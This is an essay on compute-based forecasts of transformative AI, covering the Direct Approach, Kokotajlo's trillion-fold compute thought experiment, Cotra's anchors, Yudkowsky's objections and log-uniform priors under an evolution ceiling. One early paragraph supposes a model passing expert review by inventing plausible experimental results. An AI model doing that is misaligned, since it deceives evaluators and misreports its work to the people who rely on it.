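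Barnett based his figures on the length of text over which Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown factor between 10 and 50, then extrapolate the scaling law to the length of a scientific paper. This convinced him that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound. His central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. He thought the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting TAI, though he suspected that the existing models were even worse.

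The bound could fail if a model could write undetectably without real competence. A judge who only reads a paper cannot always tell whether its experiments took place, so a model might pass by inventing plausible results. Barnett assumed that only a process that does the science properly could produce papers of truly high quality. That is reasonable for an ideal judge with unlimited means of checking, but less so for a human expert who has only the manuscript and a few hours to review it.

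Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted their formula to internet text, and it doesn't account for data quality. One reader of Barnett's proposal pointed out that developers had probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. Adding other kinds of text might keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science. The worked case would also need several times 10^18 tokens, more than ten million times what GPT-3 trained on. These methods may not account for whether developers can find or generate that much useful data.

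The formula was fitted on training runs more than ten orders of magnitude smaller than the one it is used to predict. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method and, for this reason, treats it as more a theoretical framework than a precise forecast. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the published formula, and correcting them made the forecast dates earlier.

With its default settings, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a median arrival date of 2029 for TAI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI said that these dates did not represent the overall views of the model's authors. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a more general Epoch AI essay, puts the probability of TAI before 2043 at only 47%, whereas the model gave 57% by 2030.

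Assumptions about growth also affect the estimated date. When a commenter entered requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP into a model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson, it produced dates of 2029 and 2044. Doubling the assumed returns to software research changed the dates to 2027 and 2033. Raising the requirement by five orders of magnitude therefore delayed the date by 15 years under the original assumption and by six under the doubled one.

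### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) needs neither a brain nor a judge. He asks readers to imagine that computers in 2020 had suddenly become a trillion times more powerful while everything researchers knew about AI stayed the same. A training run a trillion times larger than GPT-3's would use about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. He describes five projects that could make use of so much compute:

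- OmegaStar is an enormous successor to AlphaStar that learns from a huge library of video games and also from text.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a vastly larger version of GPT-3, with many copies working together on different parts of a problem.
- Crystal Nights is an artificial evolution of creatures in a simulated world, named after a short story by Greg Egan in which someone attempts this.
- Skunkworks is an automated engineering programme that searches through huge numbers of designs and tests them in detailed physical simulations.
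- Neuromorph is a model based on scans of a brain, with training to fill in whatever the scans miss.

He thinks it very likely that at least one of these projects would lead to transformative AI. If he is right, the compute requirement with 2020 ideas is probably no more than about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, whichever project succeeds. Like the evolution anchor, this is an upper bound, but it is more than five orders of magnitude lower.

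The thought experiment specifies an amount of compute, which makes the disagreement about whether more compute is enough less vague. Cotra's weights imply only about a 50% chance that 3 × 10^35 FLOP would have been enough in 2020. Her short-horizon, lifetime and genome anchors mostly fall below that level, her medium-horizon anchor extends both above and below it, and nearly everything else lies above it. Anyone who finds Kokotajlo's projects convincing should therefore shift a large part of Cotra's probability to lower compute requirements, which means earlier dates.

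The projects make a more convincing case if their chances of failure are independent. Five independent projects, each with a 40% chance of success, would give a 92% chance that at least one works. But several of them need the same things besides compute, such as rich simulated environments and good ways to measure success. If those were missing, OmegaStar, Crystal Nights and Skunkworks might all fail. Crystal Nights would also have less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that evolution used, so it could only succeed if its designers were far more efficient than natural selection.

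OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) support the argument more strongly than the other three, since they enlarge systems that already worked. Amp(GPT-7) is also the closest of the five to what developers have built since. Still, Kokotajlo's ceiling is an informed judgment about hypothetical machines, and it gives someone who doubts that larger language models would learn to do research little new reason to change their mind.

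### How far the estimates spread, and why forecasters prefer them

| Estimate | Stopping point | Compute requirement, FLOP | Algorithms of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, short horizon | Roughly brain-sized model | 10^31 | 2020 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized model | 3 × 10^34 | 2020 |
| Cotra, long horizon | Roughly brain-sized model | 10^38 | 2020 |
| Barnett, central range | Scientific writing that a judge cannot identify | 10^30 to 10^35 | 2022 |
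| Barnett, hard upper bound | The same | 10^40 | 2022 |
| Kokotajlo, ceiling | At least one of five projects succeeds | about 3 × 10^35 | 2020 |

The figures in the table range from 10^30 to 10^40 FLOP, and the ranges behind them are wider. Most of the central values are between 10^30 and 10^35, well below the evolution anchor's 10^41. But the long-horizon estimate is only three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, and Barnett's hard bound is only one order below it, so extrapolating from machine learning does not guarantee an early date.

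People prefer these methods mainly because they are based on measurements of the kind of system that developers are building. Scaling laws and the forecast both concern neural networks running on computer chips, whereas the evolution anchor has to draw conclusions about computers from worms. Developers also test scaling laws whenever they train a larger model, so they can discover an error within a few years, as they did with the amount of data that language models need. New evidence about the computation of ancient worms will arrive much more slowly, if at all.

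Epoch AI's essay on the compute-based framework gives further reasons to base the extrapolation on compute. Nearly all the most impressive systems of the preceding decade, including GPT-4, used amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980. Researchers repeatedly found that simple methods began to work once computing became cheap enough. The essay tentatively suggests that even progress in algorithms depends on compute, because some ideas work only at large scale and researchers need computers to test new ones.

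Extrapolation also requires performance to rise predictably with compute. Individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree about how common this is. The essay argues that average performance across many tasks is more predictable. On two broad collections of test questions, BIG-bench and MMLU, average scores rose fairly smoothly with scale. Most jobs also require many skills, so progress in automating them should look more like the average than like any single test. This supports forecasts a few steps ahead of current systems, but gives much weaker support for extrapolating across ten orders of magnitude, because nobody has tested whether the same relationship holds over that range.

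The measured trend is also only part of each estimate. Scaling laws don't show whether a transformative system needs a one-minute or a one-year training horizon, or how quickly an expert would notice that a machine had written a paper. Most of the spread in the estimates comes from inputs like these. The machine-learning methods still have an advantage over the evolution anchor, because some of their uncertain inputs concern systems that researchers can experiment on.

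In 2026, forecasters still combine spending, hardware improvements and algorithmic progress to estimate effective compute, though with better data. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's model used updated growth rates based on Epoch AI's measurements from 2020 to 2025. But many forecasters now extrapolate the abilities of finished models directly, without first estimating a total compute requirement. Kokotajlo's recent forecasts use task time horizons, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's task time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

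Researchers measure a task time horizon by giving existing models tasks that people have also done, whereas Cotra's training horizon is an assumption about how a future model will learn. A forecaster who extends the trend in task time horizons doesn't have to guess how many FLOP a transformative system needs, but still has to decide how long a task the system must be able to complete and judge how well success on test tasks carries over to real work.

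## The case that neither number is informative

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should discard both kinds of estimate. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations, he argues that the amount of computation performed by brains or by evolution is almost no evidence about when people will build AI, and that Cotra's use of neural networks does not solve the problem. He nevertheless expected AI sooner than she did.

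Some of his objections apply only to totals taken from biology. Others count just as much against a forecast that relies on scaling laws.

### Moravec's forecast

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He extrapolated from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of the rest of the brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they did in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec concluded that strong AI would also arrive around 2010.

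Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a brain but left out the compute needed to train one. The omission seems obvious only in hindsight. In 1988 most AI systems were hand-written programs, and networks more than a few layers deep could not be trained properly, so Moravec could not have included the compute for a method that hardly existed. The unnamed forecaster of 2006 corrected his mistake by counting the compute used in evolution's search, and Cotra corrected that forecaster by counting the compute used to train neural networks. Yudkowsky expects the next change in methods to make her figure obsolete too.

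Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay think he misrepresents Moravec. They quote passages in which Moravec expects a $10 million machine to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, but a $1,000 machine to do so only by 2030, with human equivalence 40 years after he was writing. On that reading, he forecast AI for about 2028, a date that has not yet arrived. One commenter also objected that a claim about what "never works" needs a comparison, since biological forecasts could have a poor record and still beat the alternatives. A single disputed failure is weak evidence about a whole class of forecasts, though it does show how someone can predict the hardware almost perfectly and still miss the largest cost.

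Yudkowsky's other historical argument is Platt's law, a half-joking generalization that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast fits it, with a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters adjust their uncertain inputs until the date sounds reasonable, and he especially doubts Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years. A commenter found a median of roughly 35 years among forecasts made since 1994 in a dataset of published forecasts. The pattern is a good reason to check the inputs, but it can't show that a particular date is wrong. Platt's law also doesn't fit every compute-based forecast, since Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a default median six years away.

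### Two searches that use computation differently

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI becomes possible once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because neurons and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AGI will use computation just as differently. The energy comparison sounds absurd because people know how cells and transistors work. They know much less about how brains use computation and nothing about how the first AGI will use it, and he thinks the computation comparison seems more reasonable only because of this ignorance.

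The total computation used by evolution is even less relevant to engineering. Unlike natural selection, researchers can work out why a design failed, apply an insight from one problem to another, and skip whole families of designs they have reason to think won't work. Yudkowsky therefore sees no point in comparing how much computation the two processes use.

Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI had improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, and had shown roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power. Progress with computation has followed something like that pattern. His reply works best for estimates that depend least on biology. The Direct Approach compares neural networks with larger neural networks, so the 20-watt example hardly affects it. The example is a serious problem for anyone who treats 10^41 FLOP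 as the likely requirement, and a moderate one for Cotra's choice of a brain-sized model.

Another reply is that the two searches are correlated, because deep learning borrowed from the brain and some researchers still study brains for ideas. If engineers copied the brain completely, they would end up with evolution's design, however different their route. But this connects the finished designs, not the searches. It makes the brain's computing power a better guide to how large a model must be, which supports Cotra's neural network anchors. It gives little support to the evolution anchor as an estimate, because engineers who copy the brain don't have to repeat evolution's failed attempts.

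Even if we don't know how engineers will build AI, the evolution anchor can still be an upper limit on the compute needed, because evolution has already produced intelligence.

Yudkowsky disputed the claim that Cotra's calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, arguing that a bound holds only if the method behind it would work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to Cotra's brain scale and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This objection is stronger against machine-learning extrapolation than against the evolution anchor, because evolution has produced a general intelligence at least once, whereas nobody had trained a network of the size Cotra described. It still applies to the evolution anchor to some extent, since engineers would have to reproduce whatever made evolution succeed.

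### Requirements that depend on missing knowledge

According to Yudkowsky, when AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law were true, the smartest people had an IQ of 190, and someone guessed that destroying the world currently took 200. Those figures would put the start of the danger 15 years away. The trend and the arithmetic would be correct, but the date would be worthless because the 200 was a guess. Yudkowsky regards the compute requirement as the same kind of guess.

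Cotra's model allows for new knowledge by steadily halving the compute requirement. Yudkowsky applies that assumption to the 15 years before he wrote. It implies a roughly 50-fold improvement, so researchers using 2006 techniques should have been able to match any 2021 result with about 50 times as much compute. He doubts that any realistic amount would have been enough. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Its designers combined models rather than training one much larger one because, at the time, wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work.

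Cotra replied in a comment on the essay that her definition of the requirement is more generous than this. She imagines a large team of good researchers who can spend any sum on compute and have two to five years to invent techniques for the problem. She thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level at the board game Go several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. Her definition deals with the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's test, but it also makes the assumption harder to check, because nobody can observe what that team would have invented.

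Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested a way to reconcile the two views. Each algorithm has a range within which extra compute improves it, and beyond which returns fall sharply. New algorithms mainly extend that range. Overall progress can then look smooth even though no single algorithm would have produced it. Vanessa Kosoy replied that this doesn't explain why one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms. Xu's suggestion also doesn't make an estimate based on current algorithms more reliable, because those algorithms may be close to the end of their range.

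That objection counts against every extrapolation described so far. It counts more against longer extrapolations, because developers might change methods several times before they could afford to train the larger model.

Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that the compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour by only a few. He thinks forecasters should consider compute, labour and time together, but study compute most closely because it has changed the most. Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour still produces steadily better algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that ideas contributed little. Both points seem right. Compute is a useful input to a forecast, but forecasters can't infer from its past growth how much a transformative system needs.

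### Why Yudkowsky expected AI sooner

Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how much compute AI requires doesn't mean it could be arbitrarily far away. Human brains show that the problem has a solution. Knowledge rarely disappears, so the most efficient known way to build an AI needs less compute over time. Hardware also improves, so at some point the available compute will exceed the requirement.

He also argues that a compute estimate based on the best method of its day will usually be too high, because researchers who want results sooner and at lower cost look for better methods. He suggests that in 1960, the way to get AGI with the fewest operations on an imaginary computer of unlimited power might have been an evolutionary tournament between programs, at around 10^43 operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which he credits with lowering the requirement by ten orders of magnitude,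 towards the computation needed to run a single brain. He expects later discoveries to lower it further.

He doesn't regard the compute needed to run a brain as a minimum either. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, including tasks that a fast chip could do with less computation one step at a time. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. A commenter disputed this figure, and another replied that energy was the wrong thing to measure, since a brain could waste energy and still use few operations. The argument about speed supports his conclusion better than the one about energy.

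Kokotajlo objected in the comments that Cotra's framework already does much of this by including a range of hypotheses and allowing for algorithmic progress. He thought the rate of progress she assumed was too slow, because she had allowed for ordinary improvements but not for the major ideas that appear about once a decade. A forecaster who agrees can change the rate and keep the rest of the model.

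Yudkowsky also raises a problem with his own position. To say that Cotra's compute requirement is too high, he must assume that her method would work with that much compute. If it might not work at all, the true requirement could be higher. In the dialogue he concedes that this objection has some force, and he separates two opinions. He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about dates, and he thinks, based on his own view of AI, that Cotra's dates are too late. The second opinion doesn't follow from the first, so someone could accept every objection to the anchors and still expect AI later than Cotra did.

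General doubt does not favour later dates either. One character in the dialogue insists that anyone who might be wrong should spread probability more widely, which would push the median further into the future. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely wide, but it implies about 99% confidence that no AGI will arrive in the next thousand years.

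He declined to name a year in the essay, though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten reports that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet on 2030, not entirely seriously. He advised adopting plans that would work with two years' warning or less.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Cotra combined six hypotheses because she didn't trust any one of them. Critics of the report object that averaging reduces only certain kinds of error. If two studies estimate how many deaths a malaria programme prevents, one from population records and the other from the number of nets people use, their average should be less noisy than either because both estimate the same quantity. Cotra's hypotheses, however, are rival accounts of what AI will require. Weighting them is a reasonable way to express uncertainty only if one of them is close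 to the truth, and generating more hypotheses doesn't fix a faulty method of generating them.

The 10% that Cotra set aside for "none of these" covers only compute requirements above the evolution anchor. The model's only allowance for an undiscovered method that needs little compute is its steady rate of algorithmic progress.

The critics draw a similar lesson from Fermi estimates, which approximate a number by multiplying several rough guesses. Suppose an estimate has five independent factors, each wrong by a factor of two in an unknown direction. Each error is 0.3 orders of magnitude, and because some cancel, the typical combined error is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of less than five. But if one factor is wrong by a factor of a million, the answer will be wrong by roughly a million too, however good the other four guesses are.

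Cotra estimated evolution's total compute by multiplying three numbers. If each were independently wrong by a factor of ten, the typical error in the total would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is fairly small. But turning that total into an estimate of what engineers need takes a fourth number, the FLOP they would need for each one evolution used. Nobody has measured this number, and an estimate of it could be wrong by far more than the other three combined. The machine-learning estimates have the same weakness, since changing Cotra's training horizon or the Direct Approach's slowdown factor can move the answer by many orders of magnitude.

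The critics also object that nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worm-like animals. They find it hard to see how the activity of each extra worm brought human intelligence closer. Defenders answer that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the median. The critics reply that if a method produces implausible extremes, its middle estimates may be unreliable too.

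The worms are a good reason not to treat 10^41 FLOP as the most likely requirement. They are a weaker reason to reject it as a ceiling, since counting irrelevant animals makes a ceiling too high. Rejecting the neural network anchors because of the worms also seems too strong, since those anchors use different inputs, such as the training horizon and the brain's computing power, which a reader can examine separately.

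### A paradigm that might take decades to find

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky about the possibility of new methods. Ahuja and Schmidt list both of them under "paradigm shift" in their summary of criticisms. According to that summary, Yudkowsky thinks the shift makes timelines drastically shorter, while Lin thinks it could add well over 30 years.

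If current methods would eventually produce transformative AI (TAI), a new paradigm can only bring the date forward. If they stop improving too early, more compute won't help, and the field has to wait for a new paradigm. The crossing-point calculation leaves out that wait. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2050, assuming that current methods work, and then sees a 30% chance that they will fail and delay TAI beyond 2050, should lower the forecast to 35%.

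Lin's worry is mainly a problem for machine-learning extrapolation, which assumes that something like the current methods will keep working. The evolution anchor depends much less on those methods. If deep learning failed, an artificial version of evolution might still succeed with a very large amount of compute, so the anchor could put an upper limit on the wait for AI. But in Cotra's projections, that much compute becomes affordable only around the end of the century, which is consistent with a delay of several decades.

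The field has changed direction often, which is one reason to expect a shorter wait. Yudkowsky describes it moving from hand-written search programs to statistical learning and then to deep learning within about 30 years, and he thinks another three decades would be enough for further large changes. Karnofsky was more cautious about expecting deep learning to be replaced by 2040. It had produced most of the breakthroughs of the preceding decade, and he thought earlier paradigms might have changed more often because they were achieving less. His point weakens both Yudkowsky's expectation of a method that needs less compute and Lin's worry, since a paradigm that keeps producing results is less likely to need replacing.

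Lin's argument now matters more to people who expect AI to arrive late. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten describes a debate in which forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless. Their main uncertainty is how long it will take to find a method that works, and neither anchor can be used to estimate that.

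## What a ceiling says about the true requirement

A forecaster who accepts that the compute requirement is probably below 10^41 FLOP still has to estimate how far below. Requirements of 10^28 and 10^40 FLOP are both under that ceiling, but they would be met 30 years apart if effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepted that people could reasonably reject evolution's total as a median estimate, but found it hard to see how it could be irrelevant. A critic in the comments thought it was irrelevant and asked its defenders what they would change if the number were much larger.

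### If evolution had cost 10^60 operations

The critic first asked what important claim anyone could base on 10^43 operations, the figure the commenters used in place of Cotra's 10^41. One defender replied that anyone who doubts this soft upper bound must accept the implausible view that a giant technology company with 10^43 operations, billions of dollars and several years would fail for lack of the kind of big idea that arrives every one to three decades. The defender thought at least 90% of the probability should lie below 10^43.

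The critic complained that nobody had used the bound to calculate anything, but did not dispute the bound itself. As far as the critic could tell, the defenders' argument would have been the same if the report had put the compute used by evolution at 10^60 operations, so the actual number contributed nothing to the argument.

Another commenter answered that if 20 orders of magnitude separate current training runs from the upper limit, a typical order of magnitude gets about 5% of the probability, compared with about 2.5% if the gap is 40. They thought this was a large change, because it halves the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough. The commenter added that plausible extrapolations from machine learning (ML) cover much of the range up to 10^40, and that a far higher ceiling would make it more plausible that those extrapolations are too low.

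The critic agreed that a factor of two would matter, but denied that anyone could legitimately divide up the probability like this. If a known method takes Y times more computation than people have available, the critic doubted that there is a 50% chance that a related method takes only √Y times more. The commenter accepted the general rule that someone who believes 10^43 operations would be enough and 10^23 would not should start by giving 10^33 a 50% chance of being enough, then adjust for other evidence.

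### Spreading probability below a ceiling

The commenter's rule is a log-uniform prior, a starting distribution that gives every OOM between two limits the same probability. It suits a forecaster who knows the limits but has no idea of the number's scale. An ordinary uniform distribution would be a poor choice here because it would imply 90% confidence that the requirement is between 10^42 and 10^43, where nine-tenths of the numbers below 10^43 lie.

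Let F be the exponent of the lower limit, or floor, and C the exponent of the ceiling. Under a log-uniform prior:

median exponent = (F + C) ÷ 2

chance that the requirement exceeds 10^T = (C − T) ÷ (C − F)

The commenters did not work out full distributions, so the figures from here on are new calculations based on their rule, with a floor of 10^23, roughly the scale of GPT-3's training run. With a ceiling of 10^43, the median is 10^33 and there is a 15% chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40. Raising the ceiling to 10^60 moves the median to 10^41.5 and the chance of exceeding 10^40 to 54%.

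Most of the central ML estimates lie between 10^30 and 10^35. With the ceiling at 10^43, the prior's median falls inside that range, so the ceiling gives no reason to think the estimates are too low. Under this prior, the requirement has a 35% chance of being below 10^30. With the ceiling at 10^60, the median is above that range and above Barnett's hard upper bound of 10^40. A forecaster with no other evidence would then think the ML estimates were probably too low, so the critic was wrong to say that nothing would change.

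The choice of ceiling also changes the dates. At 0.4 OOMs a year, effective compute would take 25 years to grow from 10^23 to the lower median and 46 years to reach the higher one. Each extra OOM of ceiling raises the median by half an OOM, which adds about 15 months at that rate. Raising the ceiling from 10^41 to 10^43 would therefore delay the median date by only two and a half years, but an error of 17 OOMs would shift it by about 21 years.

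The result also depends on the choice of prior. The same commenter would not use a log-uniform prior for vastly larger ranges. If 2^(2^100) operations were enough for some task and 2^(2^10) were not, a log-uniform prior would put the median at about 2^(2^99), which is practically close to the top. The commenter would sooner guess about 2^(2^50), which roughly halves the exponent of 100 instead of the number of orders of magnitude.

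This alternative spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 then gets the same probability as going from 10^40 to 10^80, because both double the exponent. The commenter seemed to lean the same way for smaller numbers, remarking that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. A log-uniform prior makes those two ranges equally likely, while the alternative makes the lower one about twice as likely. Its formulas are:

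median exponent = √(F × C)

chance that the requirement exceeds 10^T = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(C ÷ F)

| Starting distribution | Ceiling | Median requirement, FLOP | Chance above 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10^43 | 10^33 | 15% |
| Log-uniform | 10^60 | 10^41.5 | 54% |
| Uniform in the logarithm of the exponent | 10^43 | 10^31.4 | 12% |
| Uniform in the logarithm of the exponent | 10^60 | 10^37.1 | 42% |

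Raising the ceiling more than triples the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40 under either prior. But under the second prior, the median stays below 10^40, so a forecaster using it would still have to judge Barnett's hard bound more likely right than wrong. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to choose between the priors for a range of 20 to 40 orders of magnitude, so conclusions that hold under only one of them are weak.

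All these figures are calculated as if the ceiling were certain, but its defenders call it soft. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% probability on requirements above the ceiling, as Cotra did, and spreads the other 90% log-uniformly below it. The chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40 becomes 23.5% with a ceiling of 10^43 and 59% with a ceiling of 10^60. The medians rise by about one and two OOMs, to 10^34.1 and 10^43.6, so the gap between them widens slightly.

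### Adding a machine-learning estimate

Forecasters can use evidence other than a ceiling. The critic asked whether immediately buying four more orders of magnitude of compute would give a 20% chance of AGI, as the rule implies. The commenter called 20% a fine starting estimate for someone who considered only the ceiling. The commenter doubted that anyone would ever do that, but still thought it better than most communities' estimates.

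A forecaster who has an ML estimate can mix it with the prior. Suppose she is 70% confident that the requirement lies in Barnett's central range of 10^30 to 10^35, and spreads that 70% evenly over the range's five orders of magnitude. For the 30% chance that the extrapolation is wrong, she uses a log-uniform prior from 10^23 to the ceiling.

Raising the ceiling from 10^43 to 10^60 moves her median from 10^32.5 to 10^33. This delays the median date by about 15 months, compared with 21 years when the ceiling is used by itself. The chance of a requirement above 10^40 is still 3.6 times as large with the higher ceiling, but it rises only from 4.5% to 16%. A much higher ceiling therefore gives someone who mostly trusts ML extrapolation a reason to take very late dates more seriously, but little reason to change her central forecast.

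Another way to combine the two kinds of evidence, besides assigning a fixed percentage of trust, is to use the ceiling to cut off the top of a wide ML estimate. For example, the estimate might be a bell curve centred on 10^35 with a standard deviation of six OOMs, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 10^29 and 10^41 and 9% above 10^43. Applying a ceiling of 10^43 and rescaling the rest lowers the median to 10^34.3 and the chance of exceeding 10^40 from 20% to 12%. A ceiling of 10^60 removes almost nothing. With this method, the evolution anchor matters only to forecasters whose ML estimates extend past it, as the upper end of Cotra's wide range does.

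Developers have also raised the floor since that discussion. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7, and has not transformed the economy. Starting the same calculations from there gives:

| Distribution | Median, ceiling 10^43 | Median, ceiling 10^60 | Chance above 10^40, ceiling 10^43 | Chance above 10^40, ceiling 10^60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10^34.9 | 10^43.4 | 18% | 60% |
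| Uniform in the logarithm of the exponent | 10^33.9 | 10^40.0 | 15% | 50% |
| 70% ML estimate, 30% log-uniform | 10^32.8 | 10^33.2 | 6% | 18% |

The medians are higher than before, because the distribution no longer includes requirements between 10^23 and 10^26.7, but the remaining distance to them is shorter. With a ceiling of 10^43, the log-uniform median is now about 8 OOMs away instead of 10. Each OOM also has about a 6% probability instead of 5%, because the same total probability is spread over fewer OOMs.

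Crossing those 3.7 OOMs without transformative AI (TAI) is only slight evidence about which ceiling is right. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of crossing them without TAI was 81.5% with a ceiling of 10^43 and 90% with a ceiling of 10^60. Someone who began with even odds between the two ceilings would now give the higher one a 52% probability.

The new floor is also uncertain. Grok 4 shows that 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough the way its developer used it, but the same compute might have been enough if used differently. The developer also had better algorithms than anyone had in 2020, so in 2020 terms the floor should be somewhat higher than 10^26.7 FLOP.

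### Whether evolution's cost limits a neural network

The critic's most direct objection was that neural networks are a different kind of method from evolutionary search, so an upper limit on the compute evolution needs does not apply to them. Networks might improve for a while as developers enlarge them, then stop improving and never reach AGI at any size. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether evolution took 10^43 operations or 10^60.

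This is correct about neural networks. But the compute requirement is the amount needed by whichever working method needs the least, so an upper limit on the compute needed for artificial evolution is also an upper limit on the requirement. The requirement can exceed 10^40 only if every available method needs more than that, and a lower ceiling on any one of them makes this less likely.

In the mixed forecast above, the ceiling affects only the 30% of probability assigned to cases where ML extrapolation has failed and the requirement depends on whatever else might work. The other 70% rests on the extrapolation.

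The objection exposes a limitation of the log-uniform prior. With a firm ceiling at 10^43, someone who has reached 10^38 without success must conclude that the last five OOMs are certain to be enough, although the first five had only a 25% chance. Under this prior, each failure raises the probability that the next step will succeed. That makes sense if the ceiling applies to the method in use, but if a network may have stopped improving, failure should lower that probability. The critic made a similar point about model size, arguing that going from 10^11 to 10^16 parameters is far more likely to lead to AGI than going from 10^26 to 10^31 after everything smaller has failed. The commenter disagreed. A ceiling that applied to networks would support the commenter, but without one the critic's view is more natural.

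### How closely one algorithm's cost predicts another's

Even if the ceiling applies to the requirement, the true figure could be too far below it for the ceiling to be a useful guide. The critic thought that programmers often make an existing algorithm ten times more efficient, but that a ten-billion-fold improvement is practically miraculous. When one does occur, it usually comes from a fundamentally different class of algorithm, whose compute requirement is unrelated to the original's. Knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations would then be no more informative about whether a different method takes 10^30 than knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10^70.

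In the commenter's experience with algorithms, by contrast, reductions from, say, 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine on problems such as those involving graphs or large sets of constraints, and the two algorithms often had strong similarities. The running time of one approach was also often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The commenter thought the same held for machine learning, but had less data there and found the examples much less clear-cut.

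Neither side gave a worked example, but textbook problems provide one for each. Suppose you want to know whether any selection of 132 numbers adds up to a given total. Checking every selection takes about 10^40 steps. A better method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the possible sums of each half, and looks for a matching pair, which takes roughly 10^20 steps. The two methods are closely related, and the second saves 20 OOMs. Its step count is about the median of a log-uniform prior that runs from a single step to 10^40.

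For sorting, by contrast, the ceiling is far above the true requirement. Trying every possible order of 34 items takes up to 3 × 10^38 attempts, while an ordinary sorting method takes fewer than 200 comparisons. A log-uniform prior between one step and the brute-force maximum would put the median near 10^19, about 17 orders of magnitude too high.

The critic said that trivial counterexamples were easy to find. The commenter replied that they do not refute the rule, because it is only a starting point for someone with no better evidence, and anyone who understands sorting has better evidence. This defence is fair, but it also shows how little the rule can support. Researchers know much more about how neural networks improve with compute than about how the compute evolution used relates to what an engineer would need, so what they learn about networks should soon outweigh the rule.

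The sorting example also suggests that the prior is likely to overestimate the requirement. People who understand a problem well can beat brute force by far more than half the OOMs, and Yudkowsky expects the same of engineers who understand minds. If he is right, the true requirement is much closer to the floor than to the ceiling, and raising the ceiling to 10^60 would mean only that brute force was even more wasteful. The prior can represent this only by giving low requirements more weight, which the second version does slightly.

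### A ceiling that nobody will reach

One defender of the 10^43 figure asked readers to imagine having no idea whether AI would take one year or a thousand, and then learning that in some particular year, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match all of evolution's computation in a few hours. Surely, the defender argued, they should then doubt that AI would arrive hundreds of years after that year.

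The critic replied that nobody has promised any such year, and that performing that much computation would be much harder than building AGI. Another commenter's comparison supports the critic's point. A hypothetical computer powered by a star's entire output might perform 10^36 FLOP per second, assuming 6 billion FLOP per second per watt. It would need more than three months to perform 10^43 FLOP. Hardly any readers of AI forecasts expect such a machine before AGI. Cotra's projections come much closer to evolution's total this century partly because they count algorithmic progress as extra compute.

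A defender answered with a thought experiment. Suppose all countries ban any AI experiment that uses more than 10 times as much compute as the largest so far. Then someone proves that 100 times as much would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody will ever be allowed to use that much, but AI should still seem closer than before. If 100 times is enough, 10 times may be enough too, or may become enough after another decade of research.

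This effect could be large under a log-uniform prior. Suppose the ceiling was 20 OOMs above the largest run before the proof. The next tenfold increase in compute would then have had a 5% chance of being enough. With the ceiling only two OOMs above the largest run, that chance would be 50%.

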